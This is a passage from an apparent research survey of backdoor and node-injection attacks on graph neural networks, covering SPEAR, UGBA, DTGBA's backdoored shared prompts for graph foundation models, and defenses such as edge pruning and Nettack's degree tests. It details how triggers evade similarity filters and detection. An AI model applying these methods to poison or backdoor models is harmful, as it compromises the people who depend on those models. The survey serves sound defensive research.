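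BAFT also rebuilds the graph. It uses an encoding of the poisoned nodes' features to approximate a singular value decomposition, a standard way to reduce a matrix to its strongest patterns. It removes edges that it classifies as useless or harmful, so the remaining edges connect nodes that are more similar. BAFT's best success rates were 88.95% on Cora, 87.11% on CiteSeer and 83.19% on Polblogs, a network of political blogs.

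Features that are common in the target class already shift a clean network's prediction toward that class. Some of BAFT's success may therefore be evasion, as with LGCB's injected nodes. Separating evasion from the backdoor's effect would require applying the same triggers to a clean model with the same edges removed.

### SPEAR: a feature trigger that changes no edges

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed SPEAR's feature trigger to work without changing the graph's structure, mainly to get past defenses that look for suspicious edges. On Cora, SPEAR changes far fewer features than ABARC or the attack by Xu and colleagues.

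| Attack | Features changed per node | Poisoned nodes | Changes edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 143 | About 81 | No |
| ABARC | 430 | Up to 135 | Yes |
| SPEAR | About 29 | About 11 | No |

The feature budget is $\max(0.02F, 5)$ for a dataset with $F$ features. This allows about 29 features on Cora and ten on Pubmed. On OGB-arxiv, 2% of the 128 features would be fewer than three, so the minimum of five applies.

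In the tests without a defense, SPEAR poisons 0.5% of the nodes in the training graph. Since 10% of the training graph's nodes have honest labels, there is one false label for every 20 honest ones. On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR poisons about 677 nodes, compared with the 160 that Dai and colleagues allowed UGBA.

#### Selecting the poisoned nodes

SPEAR first trains a GCN on the clean data and uses it to classify the unlabeled nodes. It measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy,

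$$H(v) = -\sum_c p_v(c) \log p_v(c),$$

where $p_v(c)$ is the probability that the GCN gives to class $c$. With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09. SPEAR takes the same number of nodes from each predicted class, starting with the highest entropy.

As in the clean-label attacks, the aim is to avoid nodes whose own features would compete with the trigger. Ding and colleagues add that relabeling uncertain nodes avoids creating strong outliers, which could lower clean accuracy.

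The selection formula includes the target class, so on Pubmed, which has three classes, a third of the poisoned nodes are nodes that the GCN already assigns to that class. The network learns less about the trigger from these nodes, although the GCN's low confidence in them makes the difference smaller.

#### Selecting the features

SPEAR uses the same features for its trigger on every node. Ding and colleagues argue that placing the trigger in different features on different nodes would confuse the classifier, and that features chosen for individual training nodes might not suit new nodes. They therefore rank features by importance across all labeled nodes.

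Let $r(S)$ measure how well the clean GCN predicts the labels when it sees only the features in the set $S$. It is a constant minus the total classification loss. The importance of feature $m$ is then

$$\phi(m) = \frac{1}{F} \sum_{S \not\ni m} \binom{F-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big(r(S \cup \{m\}) - r(S)\big).$$

This is a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides the result of a joint effort among the participants. Here, it averages how much adding feature $m$ improves the network's predictions, over all possible sets of other features.

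Suppose there are only two features. With neither, $r$ is 0. With only the first it is 4, with only the second it is 2, and with both it is 5. The first feature adds 4 if it is included before the second and 3 if it is included after, so its importance is the average, 3.5. The second adds 2 if it is included before the first and 1 if it is included after, so its importance is 1.5. The two importances add up to 5, the value of $r$ with both features.

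Exact calculation is impossible for real datasets, since even the 128 features of OGB-arxiv would require evaluating about $10^{38}$ sets per feature. Any practical version has to estimate the values from a sample. SPEAR then takes the highest-ranked features that the budget allows, skipping those on a list of protected attributes.

This score measures how much a feature helps with correct predictions in general and doesn't depend on the target class. Using it still makes some sense, because a feature that separates the classes well usually has very different weights for different classes, so changing its value can change the prediction a lot.

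#### Generating the values

The generator decides how much to change each selected feature. Unlike UGBA's generator, it also takes the node's neighborhood into account. The surrogate GCN first combines the features within a few hops of the node into a short vector $h_v$, with 32 to 80 numbers depending on the dataset. A small two-layer network $T$ turns this vector into changes to the selected features:

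$$x'_v = x_v + T(h_v).$$

The trigger has to outweigh the neighbors' influence on the node's predicted class. Two nodes with the same features may therefore need different triggers if one has many neighbors that strongly indicate another class.

As in UGBA, training alternates between the surrogate model and the trigger generator. The generator is trained on all correctly labeled nodes so that its triggers also work on nodes outside the small poisoned set.

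Ding and colleagues report that the attack works best when the part that reads the neighborhood has the same architecture and parameters as the surrogate. They suggest that the generator then receives the same information that a backdoored network uses to make its decision.

### How well SPEAR works without a defense

The next table compares the success rates of SPEAR and three attacks that use trigger nodes, at the same rate of poisoned nodes. DPGBA, Zhang and Dai's attack, generates trigger nodes that resemble the normal data. The last two columns show clean accuracy.

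| Dataset | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.79% | 96.05% | 95.67% | 98.85% | 83.49% | 83.96% |
| Pubmed | 92.49% | 93.17% | 95.64% | 95.03% | 84.93% | 85.08% |
| OGB-arxiv | 74.99% | 97.39% | 94.65% | 96.95% | 65.60% | 66.91% |

SPEAR has the best score only on Cora, but it is within half a point of the best on OGB-arxiv and within about 0.6 points on Pubmed. This is a strong result because SPEAR changes only 5 to 29 features, while the other attacks could add three nodes and choose all of their features. SPEAR's clearer advantage is that it withstands several defenses aimed at trigger nodes.

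The attack's success rate depends little on the choice of network. On OGB-arxiv, triggers that Ding and colleagues fitted to a GCN surrogate succeeded 96.86% of the time against GAT and 97.93% against GraphSAGE. When they used GraphSAGE as the surrogate instead, the success rate was 98.26% on Cora, 97.95% on Pubmed and 92.99% on OGB-arxiv.

SPEAR also trains quickly. Its generator took about eight seconds on Pubmed, roughly a fifth of UGBA's time and a fiftieth of DPGBA's. These times are for the generator, so they may not include ranking the features, which could be slow when there are many of them.

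SPEAR succeeds more often when it can poison more of the training graph or change more features, but its success rate is already high with very small budgets. It succeeded more than 89% of the time on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv with 0.05% of the training graph poisoned, which is about eight nodes on Pubmed. It also remained highly effective on OGB-arxiv when it could change just one of the 128 features.

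Eight false labels probably didn't teach the network an entirely new association. The generator uses features that already matter to a clean network and fits their values to a surrogate trained on the same correct labels. Many of these triggers might therefore work on a clean model too. Ding and colleagues didn't test this, so we can't tell how much of SPEAR's success depends on poisoning.

### Which parts of SPEAR matter

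To measure how much the neighborhood helps, Ding and colleagues used an ordinary neural network in place of the part that combines a node's features with those of its neighbors. The success rate fell by 22.47 points on Cora, 4.48 on Pubmed and 1.14 on OGB-arxiv.

They attribute the large drop on Cora to its simple local structure and high homophily. This doesn't explain the difference from Pubmed, where homophily by class is almost the same. Cora also has the most features and the fewest labeled nodes. An ordinary network with more than 1,400 inputs and only about 200 labeled examples may generalize badly, whereas the surrogate has already learned which words matter.

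The attack also did worse when it chose the poisoned nodes or the features at random. Ranking the features helped more on datasets with more features.

This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who found that random features worked as well as the others. Trigger size may explain the difference. A random tenth of Cora's words will include many informative ones, while SPEAR changes only 2%, so it has less room for useless features. The two attacks also set the feature values differently, and nobody has compared the same ways of choosing features at different trigger sizes.

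### A loss with the wrong sign

A limit on the number of changed features doesn't limit the size of the changes. Ding and colleagues therefore add a second term to the generator's loss, which they call self-similarity. They want it to keep each triggered node close to its original features. As printed, the term is

$$\sum_{v \in V_P} -\log\big(1 + \alpha\,(1 - \cos(x_v, x'_v))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets its strength. The generator minimizes this loss, so it prefers lower values. With $\alpha = 1$, the term is 0 when the features stay the same, −0.69 when the old and new vectors are at right angles, and −1.10 when they point in opposite directions. The printed formula therefore rewards the generator for making the node less similar to its original. Without the minus sign, it would do what Ding and colleagues intend.

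The mistake may exist only in the paper. The README for the official code, ICT-FinD-Lab's *SPEAR*, lists UGBA as the project's basis but doesn't describe the loss. Anyone reproducing the attack would need to check the sign in the code before drawing conclusions about how subtle the triggers are.

In the tests without a defense, the sign may not matter much because the term is weak. Ding and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 there, so even a trigger that turns a node's feature vector by 90 degrees changes the loss by less than 0.1. For comparison, a node that the surrogate puts in the target class with 50% probability adds 0.69 to the main part of the loss. The main part also includes about 20 times as many nodes.

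Pan and Chen measured how similar nodes were to their combined neighbors in graphs that SPEAR had poisoned. Their results suggest that SPEAR's changes can be very large.

| Dataset | Clean nodes | Nodes with SPEAR's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.176 | 0.121 |
| Pubmed | 0.264 | 0.089 |
| Flickr | 0.320 | 0.310 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.814 | 0.085 |

On Flickr, the trigger barely changes how similar a node is to its neighbors. On OGB-arxiv, that similarity nearly disappears, although the standard budget allows the attack to change only five of 128 features. To have this effect, the new values must be far larger than the old ones. If the trigger is unrelated to the node's original features and to those of its neighbors, its norm must be about nine times that of the node's whole original feature vector. This estimate is rough, partly because SPEAR selects uncertain nodes, which may have been less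 similar to their neighbors before the attack.

This also helps explain how a single feature can be enough. A large value can make up for a small budget, just as it can make up for a small influence weight. The number of changed features is a poor measure of how conspicuous a trigger is unless their values are also limited.

### Can an attacker make these changes?

All of these experiments edit the feature matrix directly. Whether a real attacker could produce the same values depends on what the features represent.

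#### Words that are present or absent

Binary features are the simplest case. In Cora, the attacker switches on a feature by adding a word to the paper. Xu and colleagues' trigger consists only of such changes, although 143 unrelated words would be hard to hide in a short text. ABARC's constraint on value types prevents the attacker from giving a word feature a fractional value.

SPEAR adds the values its generator produces, and its published equations don't round them to 0 or 1. A triggered paper on Cora could therefore have a word feature of 0.4 or −3, which no edit to its text could produce. Rounding the values would make the attack feasible, but it would also prevent large values from making up for the small budget. SPEAR's 98.85% on Cora may therefore overstate what an attacker could achieve by editing papers.

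Pubmed's features are fractional word weights, so a value of 0.4 can be genuine. But such weights usually depend on how often a word occurs relative to the rest of the text. Adding one word then changes the weights of the others, so the attacker can't set ten of them independently.

#### Embeddings

Each paper in OGB-arxiv has 128 features, which are the average of numerical vectors, or embeddings, for the words in its title and abstract. No single feature corresponds to a word. If an abstract has $n$ words with average $x$, adding a word with embedding $e$ changes the average to

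$$x + \frac{e - x}{n+1}.$$

Adding one word to a 150-word text moves the average 1/151 of the way toward that word's embedding, usually changing all 128 features at once. An attacker who edits the text therefore has no practical way to change only five features. The average also stays within the range of the word embeddings, however many words the attacker adds. SPEAR's trigger on OGB-arxiv requires access to the stored feature values, and someone with that access could probably do more damage in other ways.

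#### Protected attributes

Ding and colleagues note that some features, such as credit records in a financial network, are hard for an attacker to change, and that changing them is likely to set off an alarm. To test SPEAR under this constraint, they made 50%, 75% or 95% of the features unmodifiable. With 95% protected, SPEAR still succeeded 95.28% of the time on Cora, 95.56% on Pubmed and 95.20% on OGB-arxiv, while UGBA's success rate fell to 91.51%, 72.46% and 69.55% on the same datasets.

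The test is milder than it sounds because it always leaves SPEAR enough unprotected features to use. With 95% of features protected, about six remain on OGB-arxiv, where the attack needs only five, and about 72 remain on Cora, where it needs 29.

On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR had to use almost every unprotected feature, yet it lost less than two points. If Ding and colleagues chose the protected features at random, selecting features by importance can't contribute much on this dataset.

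In practice, though, protected features aren't chosen at random. A bank guards credit records because they are so informative about a customer, and a model is likely to rely on them for the same reason. A harder test would protect the features that SPEAR ranks highest and leave the attacker with the least informative ones.

The comparison with UGBA is also less relevant here because UGBA writes its trigger into new nodes, and an attacker who opens a new account can often fill in attributes that would be hard to change on an established one.

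#### Editing the text instead of its embedding

In *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025) study attacks on graph foundation models in which the attacker can edit only text. These are large pre-trained models that combine a graph network with a language model. The language model automatically converts each node's text into features, so users never handle the features directly.

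Here the backdoor is in the prompt, a small learned vector that a user adds to every node's features to adapt a pretrained model to a new task without changing the model itself. People share prompts on open platforms, and the attacker publishes one that works normally until a trigger appears. The attacker controls the prompt's entire training, which gives them much more power than adding false labels to someone else's data would.

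When Xue and colleagues restricted existing attacks to structural triggers, without letting them optimize the trigger nodes' features, GTA, UGBA and a third attack lost most of their effect on the foundation model GraphCLIP. These attacks evidently depend heavily on setting trigger features to exact values, even though researchers usually describe their triggers as subgraphs.

Xue and colleagues' own attack, DTGBA, uses two triggers together. A large language model rewrites the target's text so that it contains a textual trigger but still reads naturally. The attacker also attaches trigger nodes, selecting the most useful texts for them from a pool prepared in advance rather than computing ideal features. The attacker can calculate the features that any candidate text will produce because the pre-trained model is public.

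An anomaly detector could flag text generated to produce certain features, because its features may differ noticeably from those of ordinary text. Selecting text from a pool also avoids this problem. Xue and colleagues report high success rates even with a single trigger node.

DTGBA suggests a more realistic way to design feature triggers for text, although it also attaches at least one node and so doesn't show that a text edit alone is enough. The attacker would search for small edits to the target's text and check how each one changes a surrogate model's prediction. Limiting the number of changed features would then help little, because a single new word can change all of them. A limit on the number of edited words would be closer to what a reader might notice.

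## Constraints on degree and on which features occur together

Whether a trigger is unnoticeable depends on how the graph is checked. A person can't inspect all of a graph with 169,343 nodes, but a moderator can open one reported account and find its new neighbors odd. A statistical test can measure whether some overall property of the graph has changed from an earlier copy. An automatic filter can check nodes or links one at a time and remove those that look wrong. A trigger can pass one check and fail another. For example, a new account with 160 links hardly changes the statistics of a large graph but is easy to spot when accounts are examined individually.

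Backdoor attacks are mostly designed to get past filters. Dai and colleagues define an unnoticeable attack as one that poisons few nodes and links only similar ones, while the DPGBA attack in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* aims for triggers that get past outlier detection. Earlier work on other attacks paid more attention to the graph's overall statistics. Zügner and colleagues argued that a cap on the number of changes isn't enough, because some attacks need many changes and the graph should still look realistic afterward. Their attack, Nettack, must therefore pass a test on node degrees and another on which features occur together. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) still uses both tests.

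### The degree-distribution test

In many real networks, most nodes have few links and a few nodes have very many. A power law describes this pattern: the share of nodes with degree $d$ is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$, and a larger $\alpha$ means fewer highly connected nodes. Nettack estimates the exponent from the $n$ nodes that have at least $d_{\min}$ links:

$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_i \ln \frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}.$$

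According to *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), this approximation is valid when the minimum is large, so it is rough if the test includes nodes with only two links.

Nettack fits one exponent to the original graph $G$, one to the altered graph $G'$ and one to the degrees of both graphs pooled together. With $l$ for the log-likelihood, which measures how well a fitted power law explains the degrees, the test statistic is

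$$\Lambda = 2\,l(G) + 2\,l(G') - 2\,l(\text{pooled}).$$

$\Lambda$ is close to zero when a single exponent fits both graphs about as well as two separate ones. Nettack accepts a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004.

The test comes from Bessi (2015), in *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions*, and the log-likelihood printed there, which Zügner and colleagues reuse, has two problems. It adds the term with the logarithms of the degrees, although Bessi's own product formula implies subtracting it. It also uses a power of $\alpha+1$, whereas the estimate above is for a power of $\alpha$. With both corrected, the statistic becomes

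$$\Lambda = 2\big[n\ln(\alpha-1) + n'\ln(\alpha'-1) - (n+n')\ln(\bar\alpha-1)\big],$$

where $n'$ and $\alpha'$ belong to the altered graph and $\bar\alpha$ is the pooled exponent.

With $d_{\min}=2$, a graph of eight nodes with degrees 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6 has an exponent of 2.63127. The attacker links three trigger nodes to one another and attaches one of them to a node with two neighbors. The trigger nodes then have degrees 3, 2 and 2, and the target's degree rises to 3. The new exponent is 2.67221 and the pooled exponent is 2.65473, so $\Lambda$ is 0.0028 and the trigger passes. The formula as printed gives 0.013, so the same trigger fails. Anyone who reimplements the test therefore has to check which version they are using.

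The test reports a difference when $\Lambda$ exceeds 0.004, a much stricter cutoff than the conventional 3.84. The conventional cutoff wrongly flags 5% of pairs of samples from the same distribution, while 0.004 flags 95% of them. Zügner and colleagues chose it because they expect an investigator to prefer false alarms to missed manipulation. In one of Bessi's examples, two samples of 100,000 numbers from the same power law give a $\Lambda$ of 0.0065, which is above the stricter cutoff.

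These percentages apply to separate samples, but the altered graph shares nearly all its nodes with the original. $\Lambda$ starts at zero and grows as the attacker makes changes. Nettack's cutoff therefore limits how far the degree distribution may drift, and its real false-alarm rate isn't 95%.

### The test for features that occur together

A similar test on how often each feature occurs would miss odd combinations. If two words have never appeared in the same paper, putting them together once barely changes how often each appears, but a reader might notice the combination. Nettack therefore checks each feature it adds against the features the node already has.

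Let $S_u$ be the original features of node $u$. Let $E_{ij}=1$ if features $i$ and $j$ occur together on at least one node in the original graph, and let $c_j$ be the number of other features that occur with $j$. Nettack may add feature $i$ only if

$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{c_j} > \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{1}{c_j}.$$

The left side is the probability of reaching $i$ by picking one of the node's features at random and then a random feature that occurs with it. The right side is half the highest probability that any feature could have. Removing a feature is always allowed because it creates no new combination.

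Suppose a paper contains the words "kernel", "margin" and "method", which occur with 4, 10 and 20 other words in the dataset, respectively. The highest possible probability is (1/4 + 1/10 + 1/20)/3 = 0.133, so the cutoff is 0.067. A new word that occurs only with "kernel" has a probability of 0.083 and passes. A new word that occurs with both "margin" and "method" has a probability of 0.050 and fails, despite having more matches, because words that occur with many others add less to the probability.

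On a version of Cora, the test changed which words Nettack added. Without the constraints, the words it most often added to neural-network papers included "david", which appeared in no original paper in that class. With the constraints, they included "probabilistic", which appeared in 25 papers in the class. The attack still succeeded under the constraints.

The test is meant for features that are either present or absent. OGB-arxiv's features are averages of word embeddings, so nearly every paper has a nonzero value for every feature. All features therefore occur together, and the test can't rule anything out.

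### A looser filter for trigger nodes

Nettack's feature test can't be applied directly to a new trigger node, which has no original features to compare with. Chen, Peng and colleagues instead compare the trigger's features with the target's in LGCB and their gradient-based attacks. They keep a feature only if it occurs with at least one of the target's features somewhere in the original graph.

This rule is much looser than Nettack's. In the example above, it would accept both new words, and also a word that occurs only with "method", whose probability is 0.017.

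Chen, Peng and colleagues report that the filter doesn't significantly reduce the success rate, which is unsurprising if it removes few features. On Cora, a typical word appears in about 31 papers, each containing about 17 other words, so it has up to 530 partners. The 18 words of a target can therefore have thousands of partners in total, counting repeats, from a vocabulary of 1,433 words. Most words probably pass the filter, although rare ones may not.

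The filter also checks the wrong combinations. It compares the trigger's features with the target's, but these are on different nodes, so they never appear in the same paper or profile. A reader would see the trigger node's own features together, and the filter doesn't require any of these to occur with one another. A trigger paper could combine words from chemistry, law and music as long as each has appeared alongside some word in the target. A better rule would add the features one by one and check each against those already on the trigger node.

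A trigger could also be detected by its number of features. Chen, Peng and colleagues report that a trigger with as many features as an average node is enough to attack most nodes. But the higher success rates in their main results require larger triggers, and on Cora even the smallest of these has 50 words, almost three times as many as an average node.

The filter also requires the attacker to know the target's features and which features occur together in the dataset.

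### Backdoors limit single nodes, not the degree distribution

None of the main node-classification backdoors constrains the degree distribution:

| Attack | Constraints meant to hide the trigger | Use of degree |
|---|---|---|
| LGCB | Features that occur with the target's | None |
| UGBA | Similar linked nodes, few poisoned nodes, small triggers | Avoids poisoning well-connected nodes |
| DPGBA | Triggers that resemble normal data, few poisoned nodes, small triggers | None |
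| ABARC | Similarity to the original node, range and type of features | None |
| HeteroHBA | Trigger features that match the real distribution, varied links | Sets the number of links per trigger node |

UGBA's penalty on degree protects clean accuracy but makes a degree test slightly harder to pass. The penalty favors nodes with few neighbors, and an extra link changes their degree by a larger proportion. One extra link raises the natural logarithm of the degree by 0.405 for a node with two neighbors and by 0.049 for a node with 20.

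*Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* criticizes GTA and UGBA for adding several edges around each target and for not constraining the trigger's features enough. Its attack, ABARC, removes edges instead, but the paper also doesn't check how this affects the degree distribution. Triggers that change only node features, such as the one by Xing and colleagues, pass any degree test because they leave the graph's structure unchanged.

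Among the heterogeneous-graph attacks of 2025, HeteroHBA comes closest to a degree constraint. Gao and colleagues note that a trigger node with too many links would stand out as a hub, so they base its number of links to each type of auxiliary node on the 90th percentile for existing nodes of the trigger's type. HeteroBA, the earlier version, uses the average.

Both rules keep each trigger node within the normal range but do not constrain the overall distribution. HeteroHBA gives every trigger node the same number of links to each auxiliary type, so a large attack would add many nodes with the same degree. A histogram of degrees could show a spike at that degree even though no single trigger node is unusual.

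Attacks that inject nodes without planting a backdoor often have similar limits. Chen, Yang and colleagues let the attacker inject only a limited number of nodes, each with a limited number of links and with features within the range of the original data.

### Would a degree test notice the triggers?

We can estimate how the test would respond to a realistic number of triggers. Take a graph with as many nodes as OGB-arxiv and an exponent of 2, in which every node has at least two links. The attacker poisons 160 nodes that have four neighbors each. With $d_{\min}=2$, the corrected statistic gives:

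| Trigger design | $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|
| A separate trigger node for each poisoned node | 0.0038 |
| One trigger node linked to all 160 poisoned nodes | 0.0046 |
| Three interlinked trigger nodes for each poisoned node, one of them attached | 0.17 |

All three values are far below the conventional cutoff of 3.84, so an ordinary test would not detect any of the changes. Under Nettack's cutoff, only the separate trigger nodes pass. They have one link each, which is below $d_{\min}$, so the test excludes them and its result reflects only the extra link on each poisoned node. The three-node triggers add 480 nodes that the test includes. Since $\Lambda$ grows roughly with the square of the number of triggers, about 24 three-node triggers would pass.

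The statistic is a poor guide to how conspicuous a trigger is locally. It barely distinguishes 160 new accounts with one link each from a single new account with 160 links, although the single account would stand out in any list of fast-growing accounts. The three-node triggers score highest, but each may look like a small group of friends.

At test time, the result depends on how many targets the attacker triggers at once. Triggering only a few would change almost nothing, but if the attacker attached three-node triggers to a tenth of the nodes, as in the experiments that measure success rates, $\Lambda$ would be about 1,460, and any version of the test would flag the graph.

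*Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (2023) treats a similar power-law exponent before and after the attack as evidence that its injected nodes are unnoticeable. The attack also increases the number of triangles, but only slightly in most cases, which the paper attributes to the very small budget. The small budget may also explain why the exponent stays similar, in which case the similarity doesn't show that the individual nodes are well hidden.

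### Objections to global tests

The most direct objection comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues, who argue that degrees have little to do with what a graph means. Shuffling features among the nodes leaves every degree unchanged but produces a completely different graph. In a citation network, an attacker could make medical papers cite linguistics papers without changing the degree distribution much.

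Zügner and colleagues could reply that they never proposed using the degree test alone. Nettack also has a budget and a feature test, and shuffling all the features would violate both. The example of the medical papers is harder to answer, because a few new citations fit within the budget, and the feature test checks each node separately, so it can't detect links between unrelated papers. Chen, Yang and colleagues propose adding a check on the similarity of linked nodes to the existing constraints.

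Chen, Yang and colleagues also object that the test needs the original graph for comparison, which someone who receives a poisoned training graph may not have. Training accuracy may not reveal the problem either, because a network can fit wrong labels almost perfectly. They therefore study only attacks at test time, when the defender has a clean training graph to compare with. In a backdoor attack, the training graph already contains triggers, so the defender can't use it as a clean reference. A platform could compare the graph with its own older snapshots, but ordinary growth also changes the degree distribution, and a very strict cutoff would flag that too.

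Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, agree that a small budget doesn't guarantee that an attack goes unnoticed. They also propose a global test, but theirs measures the change in degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others with a similar degree. Unlike the degree distribution, which only counts links, assortativity takes into account which nodes the attacker connects.

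*Structack* (2021) adds a test of local clustering, the share of a node's pairs of neighbors that are linked to each other. If a target has four neighbors and three of their six pairs are linked, its clustering is 0.5. Attaching one trigger node creates four new pairs, none of them linked, and lowers the clustering to 0.3. This is a large change for one node, but the test compares the distribution of clustering over the whole graph, so a few such changes would be hard to detect.

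Examining the target's neighborhood directly avoids this dilution. *DeepInsight* (2021) found that Nettack leaves local traces despite its constraints. It raises the target's degree and other centrality measures, and on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed it tends to link the target to nodes with few links. On the denser Polblogs network, it instead tends to increase the number of neighbors the target shares with other nodes.

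Attaching a trigger node often adds a link to a node with few other links. Many genuine new accounts look the same, so a filter based on degree alone would also remove many honest users.

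## Constraints on feature similarity and homophily

A filter based on degree can't tell a trigger node from a genuine newcomer, but features may give the trigger away. The argument for filtering edges by feature similarity has four steps:

1. In most real graphs, edges link nodes with similar features.
2. An attacker who optimizes a trigger only for its effect on predictions ends up with features unlike the target's.
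3. Trigger edges are therefore among the least similar edges in the graph.
4. A defender can remove the least similar edges and lose little that the model needs.

Dai and colleagues use this argument to motivate both a defense and UGBA, the attack they designed to get past it.

### Cutting the least similar edges

The defense, Prune, removes the edges whose two nodes have the lowest cosine similarity between their features. This can disconnect a trigger, but the poisoned node keeps its false label. A stricter variant, Prune+LD ("label discarding"), also discards the labels of both nodes on every removed edge.

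Dai and colleagues tested both on OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes and a GraphSAGE network, cutting the 10% of edges that joined the least similar nodes. The table shows attack success rates, and its last column shows the accuracy of a model trained on the clean graph.

| Defense | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 70.8% | 94.8% | 65.5% |
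| Prune | 8.9% | 31.2% | 1.4% | 62.2% |
| Prune+LD | 3.2% | 15.3% | 0.04% | 62.6% |

Prune affects GTA's optimized triggers most, as expected from step 2. SBA-Samp also fails, even though its trigger nodes copy their features from real papers and can look normal on their own. Prune compares pairs of nodes, and a paper picked at random usually has less in common with the target than the papers the target cites do.

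Discarding labels is indiscriminate. If the removed edges were spread evenly over the graph, a node with four neighbors would have a 34% chance of losing its label, and a node with 20 neighbors an 88% chance. In the tests on backdoored graphs, Prune+LD's clean accuracy averaged 2.9 points below Prune's on Cora, which has only about 200 labeled nodes, and 1.0 point below on Pubmed. Discarding labels did not reduce clean accuracy on Flickr or OGB-arxiv.

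### UGBA's similarity constraint

UGBA requires every trigger edge to have a cosine similarity of at least $T$. This applies to the edge between the trigger and the target and to the edges inside the trigger. A hard rule would be difficult to optimize, so the generator's loss includes a penalty instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{v \in V} \; \sum_{(j,k) \in E_v} \max\big(0,\; T - \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k)\big),$$

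where $E_v$ contains the edges of the trigger made for node $v$. The sum covers all nodes in the training graph, not just the poisoned ones, so that the generator learns to match targets it hasn't seen.

Suppose $T = 0.8$, the target has features (3, 4) and the attached trigger node has features (5, 0). Their cosine similarity is 15/(5 × 5) = 0.6, so this edge adds 0.2 to the loss. If the generator changes the trigger's features to (4, 3), the similarity rises to 24/25 = 0.96 and the penalty falls to zero. Raising the similarity further would not reduce the loss, so training can then focus on the attack.

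Dai and colleagues set $T$ to 0.8 on OGB-arxiv and 0.5 on the other three datasets. To remove about 10% of edges, they set Prune's threshold to roughly 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on Pubmed, 0.4 on Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. The next table gives attack success rates averaged over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT.

| Dataset | GTA, no defense | GTA, Prune | GTA, Prune+LD | UGBA, no defense | UGBA, Prune | UGBA, Prune+LD |
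|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.25% | 17.63% | 18.35% | 96.95% | 98.89% | 95.30% |
| Pubmed | 86.64% | 28.10% | 22.00% | 92.27% | 92.87% | 93.06% |
| Flickr | 88.64% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 97.43% | 90.34% | 96.81% |
| OGB-arxiv | 75.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 96.59% | 93.07% | 90.95% |

With pruning, UGBA's success rate stays above 90% except against GAT on Flickr, where it falls to 72.2% with a standard deviation of 27.5 points. GTA loses nearly all its effect, and its remaining successes on Cora and Pubmed may mostly be nodes that the model would have put in the target class anyway.

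Pan and Chen found the same pattern with a GCN and, in most cases, more poisoned nodes. With Prune, GTA succeeded 20.59% of the time on Cora, 21.88% on Pubmed and less than 0.1% on the other two datasets, while UGBA succeeded between 92.73% and 100% of the time.

#### Is the constraint responsible?

UGBA also selects its poisoned nodes more carefully than GTA, so comparing the two attacks doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. Dai and colleagues removed only the penalty in an ablation on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, and they report that the full attack beat this variant by a large margin under Prune+LD. A histogram of edge similarities on OGB-arxiv supports the same explanation, because GTA's trigger edges have low scores while UGBA's have scores similar to those of genuine edges.

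They also varied $T$ while attacking a GCN defended with Prune+LD. The attack needed a $T$ above 0.2 on Pubmed and above 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. These values are roughly the pruning thresholds for those datasets, so the constraint seems to work simply by keeping trigger edges above the threshold. UGBA usually sets $T$ to 0.8, which is right at the limit for OGB-arxiv.

Dai and colleagues write that UGBA generally does well when the weight of the penalty is at most 1, but they list the tested values as 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200. Only 0 is in that range, and it turns the constraint off, so one of the two statements must contain an error.

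### Where the idea came from

UGBA's constraint resembles HAO, a term that Chen, Yang and colleagues introduced a year earlier to help nodes injected at test time evade similarity filters. They found that without HAO, injecting nodes does more damage than editing existing edges only when the model is undefended.

They also offer an explanation for step 2. The attack changes the injected node's features to push the target away from its correct class, and the target's own features usually indicate that class. Optimizing the attack therefore tends to make the two nodes less similar. Their proof covers a linearized network in which all nodes of a class have identical features, so it describes only a tendency in real graphs.

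Their constraint limits how far an attack may shift the distribution of homophily over the graph's nodes. Enforcing this strictly failed, because deleting every link that violated it would have deleted all the injected links. HAO, short for harmonious adversarial objective, therefore subtracts a reward from the attack's loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HAO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|V_{\text{inj}}|} \sum_{u \in V_{\text{inj}}} h_u,$$

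where $V_{\text{inj}}$ is the set of injected nodes, $h_u$ is the homophily of node $u$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. HAO rewards an average, so one very similar node can make up for a dissimilar one. UGBA penalizes each edge separately and stops at $T$, which suits an attacker who expects a filter with a fixed cutoff.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested five injection attacks on Cora and recorded the accuracy of the best similarity-based defense, which was 85.74% without an attack. The attacks lowered it only to 83.07–83.61% without HAO, but to 42.18–56.95% with HAO.

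### Three things called homophily

Edge similarity, which Prune and UGBA use, is the cosine similarity of the two nodes that an edge links. Chen, Yang and colleagues mainly use a node-level measure, which compares a node with all its neighbors combined:

$$h_u = \mathrm{sim}(r_u, x_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\, x_j,$$

where $N(u)$ contains the neighbors of $u$ and $d_j$ is the degree of node $j$. They prefer it because it weights neighbors by degree, much as a GCN does.

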